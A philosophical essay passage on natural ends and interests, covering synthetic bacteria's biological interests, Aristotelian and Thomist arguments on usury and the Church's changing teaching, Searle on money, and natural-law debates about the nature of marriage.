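Holm adapts the organisational account of function to base interests on what an organism is doing now. He proposes that an organism has a biological interest in something if and only if that thing contributes to the organism's self-maintenance. Arto has an interest in its membrane because the membrane helps maintain the cell, whatever Arto's history. The oncomouse has no interest in its cancer, because the cancer destroys the body that sustains it. Holm's proposal is easier to apply than one based on history, since we can watch a cell working but may never learn what its ancestors went through.

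As it stands, Holm's definition gives a bacterium no interest in dividing, because splitting in two doesn't help the cell maintain itself. Yet biocentrists usually count reproduction among the goals of organisms.

Holm is more concerned that his definition covers too much. Candle flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves, so both would have interests. He could exclude the flame by requiring distinct parts, as Mossio and colleagues do, but he prefers to accept that both have interests. He leaves open whether those interests matter morally. Basl finds this harder to accept than the consequences of his own view, because he takes a natural hurricane to be a perfect example of something with no purpose. García-Valdecasas raises a similar objection to theories of this kind, arguing that autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up the reaction, meets their criteria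 but has no ends.

Coyne (2019), in *The Ethics and Ontology of Synthetic Biology*, draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas to offer a better way to separate organisms from flames and cars. A car burns petrol, but the petrol never becomes part of the car. An organism rebuilds itself out of what it eats, keeping its form while its matter changes. The matter in a fire also changes constantly, but Coyne denies that this preserves a form as metabolism does. Coyne thus gives a reason, which Basl and Sandler thought was missing, for treating life as relevant, namely that an organism exists only as long as it keeps itself going, whereas a switched-off car is still a complete car.

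On this view, the synthetic bacterium has two kinds of end. Its makers chose some of its features for purposes of their own, but it also acts to stay alive, and that end is its own. Coyne says the same of farm animals and genetically modified crops, though people have designed less of their makeup. An organism that engineers designed only to die might be an exception, because its makers' purpose would override its tendency to survive.

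Coyne also accuses Basl and Sandler of treating natural selection as a designer. This seems unfair, since they say outright that nature has nothing in mind, but Coyne's point about metabolism stands without the accusation.

### Who benefits from the membrane

Both Coyne and Holm identify something the bacterium does for itself, but they still have to explain why its survival is good for it. Moosavi thinks nobody can explain this by starting from purely causal facts, whether about past selection or present self-maintenance. She mainly criticizes Basl's account, in which she finds two unsupported steps.

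Basl first infers an end from a causal history. Moosavi borrows an example from Bedau in which a stick floating down a river gets pinned against a rock. The stick creates a backwash that holds it in place. It stays there because of this effect, but not *in order to* create a backwash. A defender of selected effects could answer, as others answered Boorse's leak, that no earlier sticks produced this one. That answer doesn't work for the clay crystals, which do copy themselves.

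Basl's second step assumes that whatever has an end benefits when it achieves that end. This is plausible for a whole organism, but it fails for organs and activities. Eyes are for seeing, but the person benefits from sight, not the eyes. An exercise routine may be for getting fit, but nobody thinks the routine is better off when it works. Basl therefore needs to explain why cars are more like organisms than like eyes.

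Holm's account has the same difficulty, because showing that something helps a system continue does not show that continuing is good. Moosavi cites Garson's example of panic disorder. People with the disorder watch for alarming bodily sensations and avoid places where they have had attacks. Both habits help the disorder persist, but doctors treat them as symptoms and nobody supposes that they serve an interest.

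She proposes reversing the order of explanation. Following Bedau and the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, she holds that we can call an effect a function only if we already take it to be good for someone or something. Functions are therefore evidence that something with interests is already there, not the source of those interests. Here is her own argument, slightly shortened.

1. Living organisms are goal-directed and have parts with functions.
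2. A function presupposes something with a good of its own that benefits from it.
3. Some functions of an organism's parts do not depend on the interests of anyone or anything outside the organism.
4. So the organism itself must benefit from those functions, and it has a good of its own.

A car fails at the third premise. It makes noise, pollutes the air and carries people, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people want from it. If an identical object came into existence in a world without people, it could still roll, but nothing would make rolling its function or standing still a failure. A car's ends are therefore derivative, meaning that they count as ends only because they serve someone else's. Basl and Sandler had argued that a designer's causal role makes no difference to whose end something is. Moosavi can agree, because her distinction concerns what makes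 something an end, not what caused it.

An artificially bred organism can have ends of both kinds. Moosavi's example is a Merino sheep, whose long wool is for making textiles only because people want them, while its heart and legs serve the sheep. In the 2010 bacterium, the watermarks help people recognise the genome as synthetic and do nothing for the cell, whereas the membrane keeps the cell alive. Saying that the bacterium has both kinds of ends seems to describe it better than calling it just an "artifact" or just an "organism". The case resembles Thompson's example of the animals that God created for their pink fur.

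Moosavi acknowledges that her argument depends on the claim that functions presuppose something good, which many philosophers of biology reject. She also acknowledges that it shows only what people commit themselves to when they say that an organism's parts have functions. It doesn't ground interests in facts that can be established independently, so it can't be used to discover which things have interests. She argues that this doesn't make it circular, because philosophers of biology argue for value-based accounts of function without considering whether trees have moral claims.

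That answers the charge of circularity, but a sceptic can easily reject the argument. In 1974 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a plant needs water only as a car needs petrol, and that human interests give plants their functions. He would deny Moosavi's third premise, and she can reply only that a tree still seems goal-directed when we imagine a world without people. Someone else might accept that the membrane has a function but think that it benefits the bacterium's genes or lineage rather than the bacterium itself. Moosavi solves the problem of scope for people who already think that membranes work for the good of cells, but her argument gives people who doubt this less reason to agree.

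### Two thousand generations

Engineers reduced the synthetic bacterium *M. mycoides* from 901 genes to 493 by removing every gene they could without stopping it from growing in the laboratory. In *Evolution of a minimal cell* (2023), Roy Moger-Reischer and colleagues reported letting populations of this minimal cell and of the 901-gene cell evolve for about 300 days, or 2,000 generations.

Removing the genes had reduced the bacterium's fitness by more than half, but the minimal cell regained the lost fitness over the 2,000 generations. Its relative fitness rose 39 per cent faster than the fuller cell's. The fuller cell grew 80 per cent larger, while the minimal cell stayed the same size. Both mutated at similar rates, faster than any other bacterium on record, so selection had plenty of new variation to act on.

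The researchers provided the conditions, but they did not design the mutations that natural selection favoured. On Varner's theory, the genes that the engineers chose to keep in the minimal cell already had functions, because they descended from natural genes. The experiment might suggest that the cell's ends began as its engineers' and gradually became its own, but on his view something like that would happen instead to the descendants of Arto, which would acquire interests only once natural selection had acted on them.

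On Basl's account, a membrane that engineers chose for filtering has the same end as one that natural selection preserved for filtering, though different processes explain that end. On Holm's account, the minimal cell had an interest in its membrane from the beginning, because the membrane was already keeping it alive. Moosavi would also say that the cell benefited from the membrane throughout. So the experiment changed part of the explanation for the cell's ends, but it gives us little reason to think that those ends passed from the engineers to the cell. The engineers did have an end of their own, which was to find out how few genes a cell can live on.

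The researchers' decisions still affected what is good for the cell. They kept the genes it needed in a rich laboratory medium, so it depends on people to supply conditions it would rarely find elsewhere. A company's decision to use the cell to make a drug would not by itself change what the cell needs, though deleting another gene might. Basl, Holm and Moosavi all hold that a technician who sterilises the flasks after the experiment does something bad for every cell in them, but none of them claims that this gives the technician a reason to stop.

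## Whether money has a natural end

Aristotle and Aquinas held that lending at interest is wrong because of what money is for, and the Catholic Church enforced that conclusion for centuries. Yet money seems to depend on human decisions. A government can announce that a banknote will be worthless tomorrow, whereas no decision could make detergent harmless to the minimal cell. If a thing that exists only by agreement can have an end that no agreement changes, artifacts may have a firmer source of values than the wishes of their makers and users.

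### Two claims about coins

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains money using the example of a builder and a shoemaker, who can trade only if they can work out how many shoes equal a house. Their need for each other's goods links them, and money represents this need by agreement. The Greek word for money, *nomisma*, comes from *nomos*, meaning law or convention, and Aristotle says that people can change money or make it useless.

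In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that usury (any interest, however low) is the most unnatural way to gain wealth, because people introduced money for exchange and not to increase at interest. The Greek word for interest, *tokos*, also means offspring, and he objects to money giving birth to money. But in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that what is naturally just has the same force everywhere, whatever people think. If money exists only because people agree on it, it is unclear how any use of it could be contrary to nature.

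The claims are consistent if whether money exists is a separate question from what money is for. A city can decide whether to issue coins and which metal to use. Shoes also exist only because people decide to make them, yet Aristotle distinguishes their proper use, wearing them, from a secondary use, bartering them. Coins could have a proper use in the same way.

This removes the contradiction, but it gives money only an imposed end, which is too weak to support Aristotle's conclusion. He doesn't think it wrong to use a thing for a secondary purpose. A man who barters shoes for food isn't doing what shoes are for, yet Aristotle says that simple barter is not contrary to nature, because it supplies what people need. Lending also doesn't take coins out of exchange, since people borrow to buy things. Aristotle adds that money serves as a guarantee that someone who needs nothing now can buy something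 later. A lender gives up that guarantee until the borrower repays him, and it isn't obvious why he should do so without charging interest.

Aristotle's better argument concerns limits. A household needs food, tools and clothing, and a good life requires only so much of them. People who trade for coin have no such stopping point, because they want more coin. He recalls Midas, who could turn everything into gold but faced starvation. He also complains that some people use courage and medicine to make money, though courage is for inspiring confidence and medicine is for health. Meikle traces Aristotle's two kinds of wealth to the difference between a thing's value in use and its value in exchange.

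The relevant end in this argument is the human good, and the unnatural thing is a way of living. But it is an argument against endless accumulation, which is different from lending at interest. A widow who lends out her savings and lives modestly on the interest has a limit to the wealth she seeks, while a merchant who never lends may have none.

Aristotle draws few practical conclusions from his criticism of moneymaking. He tells how Thales hired all the olive presses in Miletus and Chios before a big harvest and then charged what he liked for them, and he remarks that statesmen ought to know such methods. Thakkar (2025), in *Aristotle on Moneymaking*, argues that Aristotle should have carried this criticism into the rest of his political theory, and that he failed to because he thought of a political community as an arrangement of offices.

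### Wine, houses and a hundred coins

Aquinas agrees that money is for exchange, but he uses this claim in a different argument. In *Of the Sin of Usury*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*, he compares wine with a house. To use wine is to drink it, so nobody can hand over the use of wine and keep the wine. A seller who charged once for the wine and again for permission to drink it would be charging twice for the same thing. Living in a house doesn't use it up, so an owner can charge rent for a year's use and still keep the house.

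Aquinas says that money, like wine, is used up when it is used. Its main use is spending, and whoever spends a coin no longer has it. Suppose a widow lends a merchant 100 coins for a year and asks for 110 back. If she instead rented him a house worth 100 coins for 10 coins a year, she would end the year equally well off, but she would have owned the house throughout. The coins became the merchant's when she handed them over, because he could not spend them without owning them. When he returns 100 coins, he has paid for what he received. The other 10 would be a price for using coins that already belonged to him, which Aquinas describes as selling what does not exist.

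His replies to objections show how the rule applies when the details change. The figures here are invented.

| What the widow does with 100 coins | What she receives | Aquinas's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lends them and charges for their use | 110 | Unjust |
| Lends them and, being short of money, pays a penalty of 4 on a debt of her own | 104 | Just if agreed, because she only avoids a loss |
| Lends them instead of buying wool to resell for 108 | 108 | Unjust, because she charges for a profit she might never have made |
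| Puts them into the merchant's voyage at her own risk, for half the profit of 30 | 115, or nothing if the ship sinks | Just, because the money remains hers |
| Lends them for display and gets them back afterwards | 102 | Just, because display does not use them up |

The last case shows that the rule depends on how people use the silver, not on the silver itself. The end of money matters to Aquinas to that extent, since coins are like wine only because they are mainly for spending. But the injustice he describes is not specific to money, because he says the same about a loan of wheat, which was not invented for exchange.

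The argument shows that the widow may not charge for the coins and then charge again for using them, but not that 100 coins next year are a full price for 100 coins today. Instead of charging for use, she could offer to sell 100 coins now for 110 later. To rule this out, Aquinas has to assume that equal numbers of coins are equal in value whenever people pay them. Yet Aristotle had noticed that the value of money varies, and if prices rise by 10 per cent during the year, 110 coins will buy only what 100 bought before. Aquinas also allows a seller to accept less than the just price to have his money sooner, so he recognises that the date of payment matters to people.

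### How the exceptions grew

The American legal historian John T. Noonan (1966), in *Authority, Usury and Contraception*, describes the ban on usury in about 1450, when it was strongest. Gratian, the twelfth-century compiler of Church law, had defined usury as whatever a lender demands beyond the principal, and three general councils had condemned it. The ban applied whether the borrower was starving or financing a business, and even hoping for profit on a loan was a mortal sin. Lenders could not charge for the risk that a borrower might not repay. But people could invest in partnerships or buy annuities, and a lender could claim compensation for an actual loss.

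Many people in the banking cities did not follow this rule. People in Siena told the preacher Bernardine that the state could not exist without usury, and he called this blasphemy. In Florence, wealthy families deposited money with banks, although most theologians regarded a deposit as a loan. The banks usually paid interest only "at discretion", so depositors had no guaranteed profit. This respected one purpose of the rule, but it did not satisfy theologians who condemned even the hope of gain.

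Over the next century and a half, theologians found ways to accommodate almost every modern form of credit. *Usury Redux*, summarising Noonan's book on the subject, explains that they came to accept claims for forgone profit as well as for loss. They called such claims extrinsic titles, reasons for payment that come from the lender's circumstances and not from the loan itself. The widow could now receive 108 coins if she had given up the wool trade to make the loan.

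They also debated the "triple contract", which combined three agreements. Suppose the widow joins the merchant's venture as a partner and expects a profit of 12 on her 100 coins. She gives up 4 of the expected 12 in return for insurance on her capital, then trades the uncertain 8 that remain for a certain 5. She will receive 105 coins whatever happens to the ship, as if she had lent at 5 per cent. Defenders pointed out that each agreement was lawful on its own. If that made the combination lawful too, people could still earn a fixed return despite the ban by making these three agreements instead of a loan.

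In 1515 the Church's Fifth Lateran Council ruled on charitable pawnshops, which Italian cities had set up to save the poor from moneylenders. The pawnshops charged borrowers a small sum on top of the loan to cover their costs. The Council's decree, *On the reform of credit organisations*, reports that critics called this usury, which they defined as seeking gain from a thing that produces nothing, without work, expense or risk. People sometimes quote this definition as the Council's own, but the decree attributes it to the critics, and the Council ruled against them. It allowed a moderate charge for wages and upkeep, provided that the pawnshops made no profit, and said it would be better still if they charged nothing.

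The last full papal statement on usury came in 1745, after a dispute in Italy over a contract. In *Vix pervenit*, Benedict XIV taught that a loan by its nature requires the borrower to return only as much as he received. Charging interest on the loan itself is wrong even if the rate is low, the borrower is rich, or he uses the money profitably. But he allowed that other grounds, called titles, may accompany a loan and justify a charge, and that people may earn honest gains through other contracts. He warned against assuming that such a title is always available.

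The "nature" in this teaching is that of the loan, not of money, and the rule covers loans of grain too. Because Benedict XIV had shifted the prohibition from money to a type of contract, a lender could avoid it by showing that he was paid for something other than the loan. The Pope denied that this made the issue a matter of words, since contracts that differ in nature have different consequences. He also declined to rule on the contract that had started the dispute.

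In practice, lenders soon no longer had to show a title. In 1830, and several times in the following years, Roman officials told bishops who asked that confessors should leave people who took moderate interest at the legal rate in peace, as long as those people were willing to obey any future ruling. Under the Church's 1917 code of law, a loan in itself gave no right to gain, but a lender could agree to legal interest unless it was clearly excessive.

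### Calvin's house and Bentham's sheep

While Catholic theologians were widening the exceptions, the Protestant reformer John Calvin attacked the argument that money is barren. In a letter of 1545, he granted that coins in a box produce nothing. But he argued that the walls and roof of a house don't produce money either, and everyone accepts rent. A borrower puts the coins to use, for example by buying a field that bears crops. Calvin still thought that nobody should charge interest to the poor, and that a borrower should gain at least as much from a loan as the lender does.

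Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, made a similar point in his *Defence of Usury* (1787). He joked that Aristotle had examined many coins without finding any organs of reproduction. A coin cannot produce another coin, but a borrower can use one to buy a ram and two ewes, and have lambs by the end of the year. The borrower can then sell the sheep to repay the loan, give the lender a lamb as interest and still be richer than before. Bentham thought adults of sound mind should be free to agree on whatever loan terms they liked.

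Bentham's example of the sheep is a good answer to Aristotle's remark about offspring, but it doesn't refute Aquinas, who didn't need to deny that borrowers can profit. He would say that the lambs belong to the borrower, who owned the coin, did the work and would have borne the loss if the ewes had died. In the same question, Aquinas holds that a usurer who trades with his unjust gains must give them back but may keep what he earned from them, because it came from his own work.

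The example does show that the lender could have bought the sheep himself. Aquinas dismissed such forgone profits because many things might prevent them. A ewe may be barren, but a chance of lambs is still worth something, just as people pay to insure a ship against a loss that may never happen. A weakness in Bentham's position is that the borrower in his example expects to gain from the loan, while a family that borrows to eat may agree to any terms. Aquinas noted that such a borrower pays under a kind of necessity, because he needs money that the owner won't lend without usury.

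### Whether money changed or the doctrine did

Catholics who believe that the Church's moral teaching cannot change need to explain this history. Crisis Magazine's *Did the Church Change Its Doctrine on Usury?* argues that only the understanding of money changed, and that money's nature and function were never matters of doctrine. The legal philosopher John Finnis best defends this reading in *Aquinas* (1998). On his account, the principle was always that a lender may charge for what lending costs him but not for the loan as such. Once there is a general market for investments, the market rate is a fair measure of that cost.

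The defence explains how the same principle could rule out interest in one place and allow it in another. In a village with nothing to invest in, 100 coins would otherwise sit in a chest, so lending them for a year would cost their owner little, and she could ask for only 100 back. In a city where she could buy an annuity paying 5 coins a year at any time, the same loan would cost her 5, so she could ask for 105.

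But it fits the record less well. Florence in 1450 offered many opportunities to invest, yet theologians there still condemned anyone who hoped for profit from a bank deposit. If Finnis has the principle right, the Church's teachers misapplied it for generations, in the places where the evidence against them was easiest to see. Noonan (1993), in *Development in Moral Doctrine*, accepts that the old rule, "narrowly construed, still stands", since nobody may profit from a loan without a just title. He adds that the rule has disappeared in practice because everyone now assumes that a just title exists.

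On the other reading, theologians revised what they called the nature of money to suit what bankers were already doing. The theologian Daniel Finn says the Church reversed its doctrine. A historian whom Coulter quotes in *The Church and Usury* says exceptions grew into a theory of interest, until interest was the norm and usury the exception. Noonan lists the growth of commerce and the testimony of otherwise decent bankers among the causes of the change. He also thinks one principle replaced another, as moralists stopped looking at the loan itself and began to consider the lender and the opportunities she gave up.

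The Medici were lending for profit well before most theologians allowed it, which supports this reading. But the reading doesn't explain why the Church resisted for so long. Koyama's *Evading the 'Taint of Usury'* quotes Max Weber's observation that the campaign against usury became more intense as capitalism developed. Merchants also designed contracts to comply with the ban, which they would have had little reason to do if the doctrine had simply followed their practice.

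The first reading seems right that a principle of fairness survived, and the second that commerce changed what people thought it required. Neither reading supports the claim that money has a fixed end. If money came to be for investment as well as exchange, its end changed. If only people's understanding of money changed, then Aristotle and Aquinas were wrong about its end or about what follows from it. And if a lender may now charge interest because lending costs her something, the purpose of money no longer determines whether the charge is fair, even if, as a defender could insist, money has always been only for exchange.

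### What people agree to count as money

John Searle, who denied that even hearts have functions apart from observers, offers a theory that would explain this flexibility. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he distinguishes things that perform their function through their physical structure, such as screwdrivers, from things that perform it only because people collectively accept that they have a certain status. His formula for this status is that X counts as Y in context C. For example, certain pieces of printed paper count as money in the United States, but their physical structure would not let anyone buy bread with them if people stopped accepting that status.

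On the evening of 8 November 2016, for example, the Indian government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The announcement ended their legal status without physically changing them, whereas no government could stop screwdrivers from turning screws just by announcing it.

Agreement doesn't make every opinion about money true, because people usually agree on a general rule and not on each note. Searle imagines a banknote that slips through a crack in the floor of the printing works and is money even though nobody ever thinks about it. A perfect forgery is not money, even if every shopkeeper accepts it. Agreement also can't change the effects of what people do. If a government prints far more notes while the supply of goods stays the same, prices will rise whether or not anyone wants them to. Aristotle's traders settled on metals such as iron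 and silver because they were useful and easy to carry, and agreement could not have made fresh fish a good way to save for the winter.

These constraints resemble Aristotle's example of a saw, which must be made of iron if it is to cut wood. They are objective, but they depend on people wanting to trade and save with money. New uses can also give money new purposes, as with the stone that villagers began to maintain as a sundial, though one person's decision cannot change what money is for.

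Searle's account explains the first of Aristotle's claims better than the second. Bankers and theologians in fifteenth-century Florence agreed about which coins were florins but disagreed about whether florins could justly earn interest. Their agreement made the coins money, but it could not settle the dispute. Even if everyone had sided with the bankers, that would not have settled it, because collective acceptance can create a status without making it just. Whole societies, for example, have accepted slavery, including its rules about who counts as whose property, and Noonan notes that the Catholic Church accepted it until the nineteenth century.

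A better reason to object to some loans is their effect on the borrower. Suppose two borrowers each owe 110 coins on a loan of 100. One bought sheep and has lambs to sell, while the other bought grain to feed her children and must now sell her plough. Under the rule in *Vix pervenit*, a charge made simply for the loan is equally unjust in both cases. Calvin's rule distinguishes them because it depends on how the loan affects the borrower. The duty to help people in need with a plain loan, which Benedict XIV himself mentions, also distinguishes them.

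Critics of money can appeal to only one immutable thing, the needs of the people who use it, whereas some philosophers derive other institutions from human nature. A parliament can abolish a currency, cap interest or cancel a debt, but it cannot change the fact that the second borrower's children need food.

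## Whether marriage has a nature that law cannot change

Aristotle thought some institutions are natural in a way that money is not. In the first book of the *Politics*, he argues that the household and the city exist by nature, although people set up households and lawgivers found cities. If he is right, something people make can have an end they did not choose for it.

### The city and its founder

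Aristotle argues that the city is natural because it is the end of earlier communities that are themselves natural. In his account, men and women come together to have children, and masters and slaves to stay alive. These pairs form a household, which meets daily needs. Households join into a village, and villages into a city, the first community that can supply everything its members need. The city comes about so that people can live, he says, but it exists so that they can live well. He adds that nature gave human beings speech, which lets them discuss what is just, so they are by nature political animals. But he also praises the person who first founded a city as the cause of very great benefits.

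The American philosopher David Keyt argued that this is inconsistent. *Does Aristotle's Political Philosophy Rest on a Contradiction?* (Depew, 1989) sets out the three claims that Keyt thought Aristotle could not consistently hold.

1. The city comes to be and exists by nature.
2. A lawgiver brings the city into being by political art, giving a constitution to its people.
3. Nothing comes to be both by nature and by art.

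Only the third claim separates the oak from the bed. *Nature and Justice* (Bryn Mawr Classical Review, 2017) reports that Keyt gave up the first claim, which he called "a blunder at the very root of Aristotle's political philosophy". People can follow a natural impulse and make something that isn't natural, as when hunger leads them to bake bread.

Several of Aristotle's defenders question the second claim. Depew thinks Keyt relies too much on a single founding act, since people act intentionally throughout a city's life. Adriel Trott treats lawmaking as a movement within the city, not the work of an outsider. *Does Aristotle's Polis Exist 'By Nature'?* argues that a city develops through action rather than making, and that its first founder may not have realised what he was starting. These are plausible descriptions of politics, since citizens keep revising their laws, but they show only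 that the source of change is inside the city. An internal source of change was not enough to make the self-treating doctor's cure natural.

Other defenders use "natural" in a wider sense. On one reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Naturalism* traces to Ernest Barker, a city is natural because it arises from natural inclinations and serves natural human ends, though it is unfinished until a lawgiver gives it a constitution. Similarly, Aristotle says in the *Physics* that a swallow makes its nest by nature. Building the nest is part of how swallows live, even though the nest itself does not grow.

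This seems the best way out of the contradiction, but it weakens the conclusion. A nest serves the swallow's end, and a city that is natural in this sense gets its end from the people who live in it. A loaf of bread would also count as natural in this sense. Swallows build much the same nest everywhere, but cities are organized in different ways. Aristotle and his students are said to have collected the constitutions of 158 cities, so the inclination to live together evidently leaves people a great deal to decide.

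Aquinas applied the wider sense to marriage in an early work that editors later added to the *Summa Theologiae*. He says marriage is natural in the way the virtues are, because nature inclines people towards it and free choice completes it. It does not happen by necessity, as the rising of fire does. He thought nature inclines people to marriage because children need a long upbringing and husbands and wives need each other's help. Modern writers disagree about how much of the form of marriage this inclination settles and how much it leaves to choice.

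### A comprehensive union

In 2013 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Windsor*, a case about whether the federal government had to recognise same-sex marriages. In his dissent, quoted in *Modern Marriage and Same-Sex Couples* (Clemente, 2014), Justice Samuel Alito described the public argument as a debate "about the nature of the institution of marriage" and contrasted a conjugal view of marriage with a newer one.

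In *What Is Marriage?*, Girgis, George and Anderson (2010) defend the conjugal view. They hold that marriage is a good in itself, with a structure that the law can recognise but cannot create. A promise binds people even if no court will enforce it, and they think marriage is similar. American states that refused to recognise marriages between Black and white people did not make those couples any less married. If a state registered a marriage between a woman and an inanimate object, the registration would not make her a wife.

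1. Marriage is a comprehensive union, so it unites the spouses in body as well as in mind.
2. Two bodies unite only if they coordinate for a biological purpose of the whole they form, as a heart and lungs do.
3. Reproduction is the only biological purpose for which an adult needs another person.
4. So only a man and a woman, through sexual intercourse, can form the union that marriage requires.

They defend the first step by imagining Michael and Michelle, who promise to play tennis only with each other until death. Nobody would call this a marriage, they argue, so the exclusiveness of marriage must concern a particular kind of bodily union. They add that the body is part of the person and not a possession, since someone who cuts off your leg injures you, while someone who wrecks your car only damages your property. In their view, shared pleasure cannot be the purpose that unites two bodies,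 because each partner's pleasure is private and some pleasures, such as a sadist's, are not good.

The argument is also meant to explain why marriage, as a union that includes the whole of each person, should be lifelong and exclusive. A union of the kind that produces children has a further reason to be stable, and Girgis and colleagues cite research finding that children do best with their own married parents. One summary they quote compares these children with children of single, cohabiting or remarried parents, so it provides little evidence about children raised from birth by two women or two men.

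The second step is the most open to doubt. A heart and lungs form a whole because each keeps the other working, but intercourse does not keep either partner alive. Girgis and colleagues answer that the couple is a whole with respect to reproduction, which neither partner can achieve alone. Someone could accept this as biology and still deny that it makes a relationship more complete or more valuable. Performing a biological function does not always benefit the organism, since some salmon die from reproducing. To get from the function of the organs to the good of the spouses, the argument needs a claim about what is good for people, and the two sides disagree about that claim.

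### Infertile couples

The law has always let infertile couples marry. In a passage that Girgis and colleagues quote, the legal scholar Andrew Koppelman argues that a sterile person's sexual organs can no more produce a child than an unloaded gun can shoot someone. A person who pulls the trigger of an empty gun behaves as if shooting, but it matters whether the gun is loaded and whether the person knows it. If sterile couples can marry, the ability to reproduce cannot be what makes a marriage.

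Girgis and colleagues reply that people give guns their function, while organs have theirs by nature. A piece of metal is a knife only because people mean to cut with it, but a stomach is for digestion whatever anyone intends. Chewing and swallowing are still part of digestion even if the intestines cannot absorb the food. They say intercourse is likewise still the kind of act that causes conception, even when a low sperm count or a problem with the ovaries prevents conception.

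The selected-effect account supports their claim about organs, since it lets an organ have a function it has never performed. But an unloaded gun is also still for shooting, so the difference between organs and artifacts does not quite answer Koppelman. His better point is that a thing can have a function without carrying it out. A heart that cannot pump circulates no blood, and a critic can likewise say that a couple who cannot conceive are not coordinating for reproduction, whatever their organs are for.

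Girgis and colleagues compare infertile couples to a baseball team that never wins. The team is organized as it is because baseball is about winning, but its members can still practise together and be real teammates. A critic could answer that a losing team is at least trying to win, while a couple in their eighties know that they will not conceive. Girgis and colleagues accept that intentions matter for a union of minds. When Einstein and Bohr discussed physics, they were united in seeking the truth only if both were honestly seeking it. But a bodily union, they say, depends on what the bodies do and not on what anyone hopes for. This position is consistent, but it relies heavily on the physical form of an act and gives people who don't already think that form is important little reason to change their minds.

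The political theorist Stephen Macedo pressed this point in *Homosexuality and the Conservative Mind* (1995). A man and woman who know they are infertile make love to express affection, give pleasure and strengthen their life together. A committed same-sex couple can do so for the same reasons. Macedo concluded that natural lawyers apply a double standard if they see the good of marriage in the first couple but not the second.

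### Other goods and other customs

Macedo's objection suggests that marriage serves several goods, most of which do not depend on the sex of the partners. Girgis and colleagues do not deny that two men can have a valuable friendship, but they ask why such a relationship should be exclusive, permanent or limited to two people if its purpose is affection. In their example, Joe and Jim live together, share the housework and want to visit each other in hospital. They say that if the state ought to help Joe and Jim as a couple, it should not matter whether the two are lovers or bachelor brothers. And if a third man, John, joins them, affection gives no reason to leave him out.

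Supporters of same-sex marriage have answers to this. Clemente agrees that too few of them have said what marriage is, and proposes defining it as a legal commitment based on consent and monogamy. Macedo defended monogamy in a later book, *Just Married* (2015), partly because polygamy has tended to make husbands and wives unequal. One can also argue that only two people can each put the other first. These are reasons for limiting marriage to couples, but they depend on how people usually live, not on an act that only two people can perform. Girgis and colleagues want a reason of principle, but their opponents can say that rules about marriage, like most rules, don't need one.

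The philosopher Elizabeth Brake accepts that nothing in principle limits marriage to romantic couples, and she wants the law to reflect that. Under her "minimal marriage", people could choose the number and sex of their partners, and which rights and duties to exchange with each. Someone might share a home with a sister and give a friend the right to make medical decisions on their behalf. Brake thinks a liberal state should support relationships of care without endorsing one ideal of love or family, because citizens reasonably disagree about such ideals.

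Girgis and colleagues reply that if each person assembles a private bundle of rights, marriage policy has no definite purpose, because the state no longer encourages anything in particular. Brake can answer that its purpose is to protect people who care for one another, which is worth doing whatever form the care takes. She and her critics agree that dropping the conjugal view removes the principled case for limiting marriage to romantic couples, which she takes as a reason to widen marriage and they take as a reason to keep the conjugal view.

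The legal scholar William Eskridge raises a different objection, based on history. He holds that societies construct marriage and that it has no essential elements. Girgis and colleagues answer that every known culture has regulated how parents relate to each other and to their children. They add that even where a man may have several wives, each marriage joins a man and a woman.

The second claim, that marriage has always joined a man and a woman, has exceptions. In 1951 the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how, among the Nuer of what is now South Sudan, a woman who could not have children might marry another woman. A man fathered the wife's children, who called the female husband "father". But this practice also supports the claim that marriage is about children, because its purpose was to give the female husband descendants.

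Differences in marriage across societies do not by themselves show that marriage has no nature. Societies have also disagreed about medicine, and there are still facts about health. Girgis and colleagues add that someone who thinks marriage is only a convention cannot complain that the law denies same-sex couples a natural right to it. That is true, but that person can still appeal to equality. A public library is a convention, and a city that opened one would wrong the residents it turned away for no good reason. Girgis and colleagues would say that we have to know what a library is for before we can tell which reasons are good. This seems right, but we can know what a library is for even if it has no nature.

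### What the Supreme Court assumed

In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that states must license and recognise same-sex marriages. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, described the history of marriage as "one of both continuity and change". Parents once arranged marriages for their children, and under the old law of coverture a wife had no legal identity separate from her husband's. Kennedy thought that abandoning these practices had transformed the structure of marriage and strengthened the institution.

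The majority therefore assumed that law and custom can change important features of marriage, but it did not treat marriage as whatever a legislature says it is. Kennedy argued that four reasons why marriage matters all apply to same-sex couples: the freedom to choose a spouse, the special importance of a union of two people, the protection of children, and the place of marriage in the social order. His argument requires the purpose of marriage to stay much the same while the rules about who may marry change.

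Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, accepted that arranged marriage and coverture had disappeared but denied that this had altered the core of marriage as the union of a man and a woman. Both opinions separate a core from features that can change, but they differ on what belongs to the core. History cannot settle this, because each side can classify any past change as outside the core.

### Two kinds of natural law

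Natural law theorists, who think reason can discover basic moral standards from what is good for human beings, disagree about how reason does this. On an older view, people start with a command to do good and avoid evil, then examine human nature to see which actions fit it. If stealing does not fit, it is evil, and they deduce that they should avoid it.

Grisez (1965), in *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, argues that this is a misreading of Aquinas, who writes that good is to be done and pursued, and evil avoided. Grisez compares this principle to the rule against contradiction, which governs all reasoning but doesn't usually serve as a premise. Practical reason has many starting points of its own, because it grasps the objects of people's natural inclinations as goods to pursue. Among these goods Aquinas lists the preservation of life, the union of male and female and the raising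 of children, knowledge of the truth about God, and life in society. People grasp that these are good without inferring it from a theory of human nature. They understand that knowledge is worth having, for example, when they begin to ask questions and see the point of an answer.

The legal philosopher John Finnis developed this approach, which avoids Hume's objection because it never derives an "ought" from facts alone. Defenders of the older view complain that it leaves natural law with no basis in nature. They can point out that, in the same text, Aquinas arranges the precepts of natural law to match the order of human inclinations. Grisez can reply that inclinations direct reason to certain goods without serving as premises in a proof. This disagreement matters more for institutions than it may seem to.

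On the older view, marriage is good because it suits creatures who come in two sexes and whose children grow up slowly, so facts about human beings can count for or against a particular form of marriage. If long experience showed that children flourish equally well with two mothers, someone who held this view would have to take that into account, though they might still object that the sexual organs have a purpose of their own.

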